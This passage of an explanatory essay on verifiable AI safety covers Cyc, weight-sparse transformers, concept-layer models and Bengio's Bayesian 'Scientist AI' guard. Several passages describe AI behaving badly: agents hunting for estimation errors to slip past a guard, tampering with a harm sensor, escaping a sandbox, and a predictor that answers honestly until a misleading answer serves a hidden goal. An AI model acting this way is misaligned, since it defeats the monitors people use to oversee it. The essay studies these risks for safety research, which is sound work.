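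Byrnes made part of this argument in comments on *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post about why some models look easier to understand than they are. The post describes a small model in which rain and a sprinkler can each make a pavement wet. Replacing the words "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings doesn't change the calculations. Cyc would also reach the same conclusion about the parent if "G417" replaced "loves" everywhere. The label "loves" shows a reader what the rules are meant to describe, but it doesn't guarantee that they describe love correctly.

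A verifier can prove some properties of a system without labels. But to prove that the system never chooses a plan it expects to harm someone, the verifier has to know which parts of the model represent people and harm.

One commenter on the post objects that neural networks are also understandable if people choose the meaning of every unit and design the weights to match. On this view, the opacity comes from learning rather than from the network architecture. The compiled transformers described earlier support this. But the objection helps only if people can write a large enough model by hand, and Byrnes doubts that they can. He accepts that a probabilistic model might need fewer parts than a neural network, but while cutting 5,000 parts to five would make a model easier to understand, cutting a quadrillion to a trillion would not help much.

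Another commenter gives examples of large models that people wrote, including the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and a simulator of epidemics. These may be too complex for any one person to understand, but they are very useful and much easier to interpret than a trained network. One reply is that a model simple enough to understand would still be too simple for general intelligence. The examples cover fairly narrow subjects, and scientists have compact equations for much of what these programs simulate, such as light and motion, but not for what makes a speech persuasive.

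A general intelligence would also keep learning. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* lists scale, continual learning and competitive pressure as unsolved obstacles to relying on interpretability alone. A system that revised its model five times a second, roughly as often as Byrnes thinks people revise theirs, would make 432,000 changes a day, far more than people could inspect. An automatic gate might keep up, but only if the system could quickly prove that each change was safe.

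### Letting AI do the writing

Lenat and Marcus suggest combining Cyc with language models. A language model could propose new rules, and Cyc could check whether they contradict its existing knowledge base. In an early test, Cycorp's staff asked GPT-3 to translate into CycL a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked nearly right, but in GPT-3's version the date had touched the object. Newer models would surely do better, but people would still need to check that each formal sentence has the meaning they intended.

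Researchers have also combined Cyc with statistical methods. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, they found many correlations between mutations and diseases, but a lot were noise. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each correlation. A chain might run from a mutation to an altered protein and then, many steps later, to weak bones. It might also predict a slightly raised level of vitamin D, which researchers could look for in the patients' records. This is a good way to test a hypothesis, whatever method produced it. But if Cyc explained a language model's answer in the same way, the explanation would support the answer without showing why the model gave it or how the model would behave next time.

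AI could also write the rules faster than people can, much as Tegmark and Omohundro expect it to write verified code. Cyc took roughly four million hours of human work. Ten thousand AI systems working day and night at the pace of Cycorp's staff would do the same amount of work in under three weeks, if they avoided the coordination problems that slowed Cycorp's larger teams.

People might then have to check what the AI had written. At ten seconds per rule, reading 30 million rules would take about 42 person-years, which a large company could manage. Reading a trillion would take 1.4 million person-years. A verifier could check the formal proofs automatically, but not whether a rule about medicine or human behaviour was true. A commenter on Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for gatekeepers thinks its ambitious version would probably fail even with vast amounts of AI labour. He thinks most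 of the difficulty is in building a formal model that predicts the world well. Such a model would have to distinguish, for example, safe code from code with an undiscovered vulnerability.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, favours well-founded systems, which engineers build by combining parts they understand in ways they understand. Probabilistic programs are one possible kind of part. They are like ordinary programs but can include random steps, and an algorithm can learn them from data. A researcher in this field, commenting on the post about interpretability, expects them to be easier to interpret than neural networks because people design the language that the algorithm uses. Using a human-designed language might reduce performance at recognising low-level visual patterns, but perhaps not at learning how the parts of a piece of furniture fit together. So far,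 researchers have used the method for small models, such as one of handwritten characters. Byrnes worries that the readable structure would disappear in a model a billion times more complicated.

*Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* proposes building a powerful, readable model of the world without an agent that acts on it. People would use the model's knowledge to solve other problems, including how to make AI safe. This would avoid having to prove anything about an agent's goals, but someone would still have to find a way to learn such a large model and keep it readable.

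### Too slow to win, or impossible to build

A hand-built system would now have to match AI that can produce hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and find ways out of a tested sandbox. Cyc was already behind chatbots in 2023, by its founder's account. But critics who call hand-built intelligence uncompetitive can mean either that it would take too long and cost too much to beat trained networks, or that nobody could build it at all.

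Under an enforced ban on opaque learned systems, a hand-built system could take thirty years to develop and still be the most capable AI anyone was allowed to run. But a developer who secretly trained a large network could overtake everyone who obeyed the ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow today's AI instead of crafting it, since they understand the training process but not the numbers it produces. They call for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, not for a switch to hand-built systems.

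A ban would not help if no one could build a general intelligence by hand. Byrnes's argument is more relevant to that question than Sutton's history, which is mostly evidence about races because it shows which methods won as computation became cheaper. Byrnes's argument isn't a theorem, and it depends on how much a general intelligence needs to know. A large organisation could perhaps write a hundred million rules, but it could not write a trillion without machines to write them. People acquire most of their knowledge by learning, as do the most general AI systems so far, which also supports Byrnes's argument.

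A ban on opaque learned systems could also prohibit the most promising way to write so many rules, which is to have AI systems write them. Those AI systems would be opaque learned systems themselves, at least at first. Legislators could exempt systems that only write code inside a secure laboratory, but the public's safety would then depend on containment, which failed in July 2026. They could limit the exemption to models too weak to escape, but nobody knows whether such models could write a general intelligence. Cyc offers little guidance because people wrote nearly all of it.

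## Trained systems designed for checking: sparse transformers and the Scientist AI

People may never manage to write a general intelligence by hand, but developers could still use gradient descent to produce systems that are easier to check. Such systems test whether training itself is the obstacle to proof. OpenAI has trained language models in which almost every weight is zero, so that people can trace how they work. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed training a predictor with no goals of its own and using it to guard other AI systems.

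### Language models with few connections

Each neuron in an ordinary transformer connects to thousands of others. Training can spread one concept over many neurons and involve each neuron in many unrelated tasks, so it is hard to say what any single part does. To discourage this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, limited the connections between neurons. They trained transformers on Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

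They then tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the model that can do the task without the rest. They froze as many parts as possible at their average values, so that those parts no longer responded to the input, while keeping the typical probability of the right answer at about 86%. The circuits that remained in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model (one with no forced zeros) that predicted code equally well. When the researchers froze only the circuit, the model did badly at the task, so it did depend on those parts.

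One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has nine connections and implements an algorithm that a programmer might well have written. A "detector" neuron near the start of the model responds to any opening quotation mark, and a "classifier" neuron gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. When the string is about to end, an attention mechanism in a later layer finds the place where the detector responded and copies the classifier's value from there. The model then writes the kind of mark that the value indicates.

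Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the text is ten symbols long. One open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the threshold separates a simple list from a nested one. But if the nested list is twice as long, its two open brackets average only 0.1, and the model closes it with a single bracket. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of error from the circuit and then confirmed it in the full model. The same kind of input also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Reading the circuit exposed a real failure, which rules out any proof that the model always closes lists correctly.

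### Readable is not proved

Understanding a circuit that looks right doesn't prove that the model meets a specification. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses only nine. To prove that the full model always closes strings correctly, someone would have to show that nothing arriving through the other 32, or through any other route to the output, can outweigh the circuit. Gao and colleagues supported their explanation with experiments on examples, which is a form of testing.

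Sparsity should make such a proof easier. A post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes sparsity's big advantage as a guarantee that parts interact in only a few ways, with no small interfering weights. Those small effects spoiled the short proofs about transformers that find the largest number. A proof has to allow for a total of 100 if a neuron adds up a thousand unexplained amounts of up to 0.1 each, but only 2 if it adds up twenty.

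But a small circuit can misrepresent the model it came from. A researcher in an Anthropic fellowship programme repeated the work on simple English sentences and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, the post about this work, also describes a nonsense task in which the model must continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to learn it. By freezing the right combination of parts, the search can apparently create a circuit that the model wasn't using.

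In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The researcher searched for circuits using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the opposite of the second name. Many circuits did this and failed when both names were of the same sex, while the full model still gave the right answer a probability of about 81%. A proof about one of these circuits would therefore not be a proof about the full model, which is the one people run. The researcher blames the search method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising.

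Developers could avoid this problem by running the circuit without the rest of the model, as Tegmark and Omohundro would do with extracted code, but a circuit that closes strings can't do the model's other tasks.

A further difficulty is that a model can have several pathways that support the same behaviour. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits from a small model trained on children's stories. On average, a 20-neuron circuit gave the expected next word about the same probability as the full model did, and removing those neurons typically cut the probability to about an eighth. But for some prompts, most of the probability remained after the removal, because other pathways supported the same word. Deleting the circuit found for a harmful behaviour therefore might not stop that behaviour.

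Interpreting circuits by hand is also slow. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time for each of the three circuits they studied closely. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated a related job, explaining when a single weight matters. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short rules that might describe those places, such as "just after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied brought back at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else brought back at most 25%. They repeated the test on ten samples of fresh text.

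In the two sparse models, about 15% and 10% of the sampled non-zero weights had a rule that reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This is good evidence that sparse training produces more understandable weights. But at least 85% of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still lack a short description, and a proof about the whole model has to account for all of them. A rule that captures three quarters of a weight's effect also leaves the other quarter unexplained.

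### What the cost means in years

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. One way to judge this penalty is to ask how long developers would have to wait before they could afford it. Suppose the computation used to train the leading models grows fivefold each year. Then a readable model lags behind the leading dense models by

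$$\text{lag in years}=\frac{\log(\text{penalty})}{\log(\text{yearly growth})}$$

A hundredfold penalty gives a lag of about 2.9 years, and a thousandfold penalty about 4.3 years. On this estimate, a readable model finished in October 2026 could match the best dense models of late 2023 or mid-2022, respectively. If growth were only threefold a year, the lags would be about 4.2 and 6.3 years.

This calculation assumes that the developer of the readable model can spend as much on computing as the leading companies, and that the penalty stays the same as models grow. The second assumption is doubtful because researchers measured the penalty on small models. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes this as a challenge. Some later models are bigger but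 less sparse. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights to predict steps in Lean proofs. The sparsest had one non-zero weight in ten, or about 42 million.

The lag could be shorter than calculated. Gao and colleagues say their training method wastes many neurons and leaves considerable room for improvement. Better training methods invented for dense models might also help sparse ones, so a readable model built today could beat a dense model trained with the same effective computation three years ago. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) found that sparse models needed 8 to 10 times less training computation than dense ones to reach the same accuracy when training text was limited. But that study was about efficiency, and the reduction may not carry over to networks sparse enough to read.

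Hardware is a more lasting problem. Modern chips are fastest at multiplying large blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On an H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the other circuits. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately, and that sparse models can therefore never be as efficient as dense ones on this measure.

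The penalty also applies every time someone uses the model. If a dense model can answer a question for one cent, a sparse model of the same ability would cost $1 to $10. The lag would disappear only if dense models stopped improving while computing power kept growing. A freeze on the amount of computation anyone could use would stop readable models from catching up even with today's systems.

Models that lagged three or four years behind could still be built, though they would be too late to win a race. A more serious problem is that harder tasks may not have readable circuits at all. Gao and colleagues admit that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". They do not expect to train frontier models this way. In a forum post also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao's team instead aims for a fully interpretable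 model at about the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) adds that the results do not guarantee that the approach will work for more capable systems.

### Cheaper ways to a readable model

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) suggests that training a dense network and then deleting most of its weights to save money doesn't produce simpler circuits, at least in an image classifier. Deleting weights made the network's connections look more modular, but the circuits for recognising particular classes of image grew slightly larger on average. Zero weights seem to help only if they are present during training.

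Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the internal states of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. The method could help people study dense models, but a proof about the dense model would still have to bound every error in the translation.

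The company Guide Labs keeps most of the network dense and makes only its last stage readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's model Steerling-8B, which has a layer of labelled concepts between the transformer and the output. Guide Labs built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label the training text. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from the labelled concepts and an unlabelled remainder. A user can see which concepts raised a word's score and turn any of them up or down.

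Adding a concept layer appears to reduce efficiency far less than making the weights sparse does. According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much training computation. They also report that as they increased the computation a thousandfold, the performance loss from adding the concept layer did not grow and the concepts became easier to interpret. These results are the company's measurements of its own product.

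The concept layer makes some proofs easy. If a developer fixes the contribution of the concept "explosives" at zero, that concept adds nothing to any output, whatever the weights are. But this doesn't prove that the model never explains how to make a bomb. The same information could reach the output through "chemistry", "mining" or the unlabelled remainder, and the transformer that decides which concepts are active is as opaque as any other.

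### Trusting the most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio's proposal restricts the system's purpose instead of the connections between its parts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls for a "Scientist AI" that would not pursue goals in the world. It could help researchers and act as a guard for AI agents, blocking actions too likely to cause harm, as the gatekeepers in ARIA's programme would. Unlike those gatekeepers, it would learn its world model from data, so experts would not have to write one.

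*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about such a guard. The guard starts with a list of theories about how the world works and gives each one a prior probability. As data come in, it uses Bayes' rule to update these to posterior probabilities, which are higher for theories that predicted the data well. Each theory also implies a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The guard uses the highest of these harm probabilities among the theories that are still plausible, rather than the average.

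To decide which theories are plausible, the guard ranks them from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Write τ* for the true theory, x for the proposed action and its circumstances, and D for the data so far. Then the bound is:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\ \text{plausible}}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D)$$

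With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every action at every time, provided that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

The proof relies on the true theory rarely looking very unlikely. When the data come from that theory, the expected value of 1 divided by its posterior never rises, so the chance that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. If it never falls that low, it always stays above α. Since combined posteriors can't exceed 1, the true theory then always counts as plausible, and the highest figure in the plausible set can't be lower than the true one.

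Suppose an agent wants to open valve 3, and the guard has four theories about the pipes. Each had a prior of 25%. To be 95% sure of the bound, the guard needs an α below 0.05 × 0.25 = 1.25%, so it uses 1%. After some data, the position is:

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of a flood if valve 3 opens |
|---|---|---|
| The drain is clear | 90% | 0.1% |
| The drain is partly blocked | 7% | 2% |
| The pipe leads into the cellar | 2.5% | 60% |
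| The pipe is about to burst | 0.5% | 90% |

The last theory falls below the 1% threshold, so the guard ignores it. The highest flood probability among the other three is 60%, so if the limit is 5%, the guard blocks the action. A guard that averaged over all four theories would put the probability at about 2.2% and let the agent open the valve. If an engineer then traces the pipe and the posterior for "leads into the cellar" drops to 0.2%, the bound falls to 2% and the cautious guard also allows the action.

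The 95% figure covers the entire time the guard operates, so the risk of ruling out the true theory doesn't grow over time, although the risk from approved actions still does.

The approach also eases the problem of specification, because developers can supply data about harm instead of a formal definition. This creates a new risk if the agent can interfere with the data. For example, as long as a flood sensor works, the theories "harm means a flood" and "harm means that the sensor reports a flood" fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the guard is very likely to keep both. It can then block the agent from disabling the sensor if the first theory also counts tampering as harm.

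### From the theorem to a trained network

The bound is useful only if the true theory has a reasonably high prior. With a million equally likely theories, α would have to be below one part in 20 million for 95% confidence. The plausible set might then include very strange theories, and if one of them predicted disaster from every action, the guard would block everything. If the true theory isn't on the list, its prior is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

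Bengio and colleagues showed the trade-off in a small experiment, a simulated game with ten levers whose payouts depend on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no settings. The game explodes if a payout exceeds a certain limit. When α was close to zero, the guard rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it rarely rejected a lever, and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guard that simply averaged. The settings have 1,024 possible combinations, so the theorem guarantees 95% confidence only for an α below about 0.00005, where the guard is very cautious.

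A computer can work out 1,024 posteriors exactly, but this would be impossible for theories detailed enough to describe the real world, so Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the posteriors. Because the theorem assumes exact posteriors, they list the effect of the network's errors as an open problem. They also ask how to make sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the guard.

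An error of less than two percentage points in the network's estimate can make the guard approve an action it would otherwise block. In the valve example, suppose the network puts the posterior for "leads into the cellar" at 0.8% instead of 2.5% and adds the difference to "the drain is clear". The cellar theory then falls below the threshold, the bound drops from 60% to 2%, and the guard approves the action. An agent searching for actions that get past the guard would tend to find errors like this one.

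Ordinary code might close part of the gap. The network could propose theories, and a verified program could multiply each theory's prior by the probability it gives to the data, then compare the results. This would catch the error in the example, but it would not show that the network had proposed every theory that matters. One plausible theory that predicts disaster is enough to justify refusing an action, but failing to find such a theory doesn't prove there is none, just as failing to find exploits doesn't prove a sandbox safe.

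Intractability blocks the proof here. Engineers who wrote an approximation by hand would face the same difficulty, though they might be able to prove a limit on its error. With a trained network, they would need a proof about its weights for every situation in which an agent might act.

LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that follows Bengio's research programme, is trying to build the Scientist AI and hopes to use it for scientific discovery and for overseeing AI agents. Several of the theorem's co-authors list LawZero as an affiliation. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the system at scale. The system is still in development, and the theorem and the lever game remain a long way from a guard for a frontier model.

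### Whether a predictor would stay a predictor

Even a working Scientist AI might struggle to compete. Leading AI companies are concentrating on agents that carry out whole tasks, while a system that only answers questions leaves the work to people. If it were used as a guard, it would slow an agent down by searching for pessimistic theories before each action, and it would block some useful actions. A company that skipped the guard would have a faster, less restricted agent. This objection is weaker where a law requires the guard, or where one bad action could do more harm than the delay.

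A developer could also easily turn a predictor into an agent. A short program could repeatedly query the predictor for the action most likely to make a company richer, take that action, and feed back the result. The combined system would behave as if it had a goal, even though the predictor had none. A proof about the predictor alone would not cover the program around it.

It is harder to know whether training would produce a predictor without goals. An exact Bayesian calculation has no goals, because its answer depends only on the priors, the data and the question, not on the effect the answer will have. But training selects only for accurate answers on the training examples. An honest network would therefore get the same training score as one that pursued some goal and answered accurately until a misleading answer would serve that goal.

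Training could also reward a predictor for influencing events if developers score it on forecasts that people act on. For example, if it publicly predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction true. Developers can reduce this risk by training only on events that happened before the predictor existed, or by keeping its forecasts secret until the outcome is known.

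Proving that a network has no goals would first require an exact definition of a goal that applies to its weights. Limiting what the network can output is much easier. For instance, if the network is a guard that checks an agent's actions, ordinary code can restrict its answers to "allow" or "refuse". The guard could not act directly, but if it had the wrong goal, it could still allow the agent to do something harmful.
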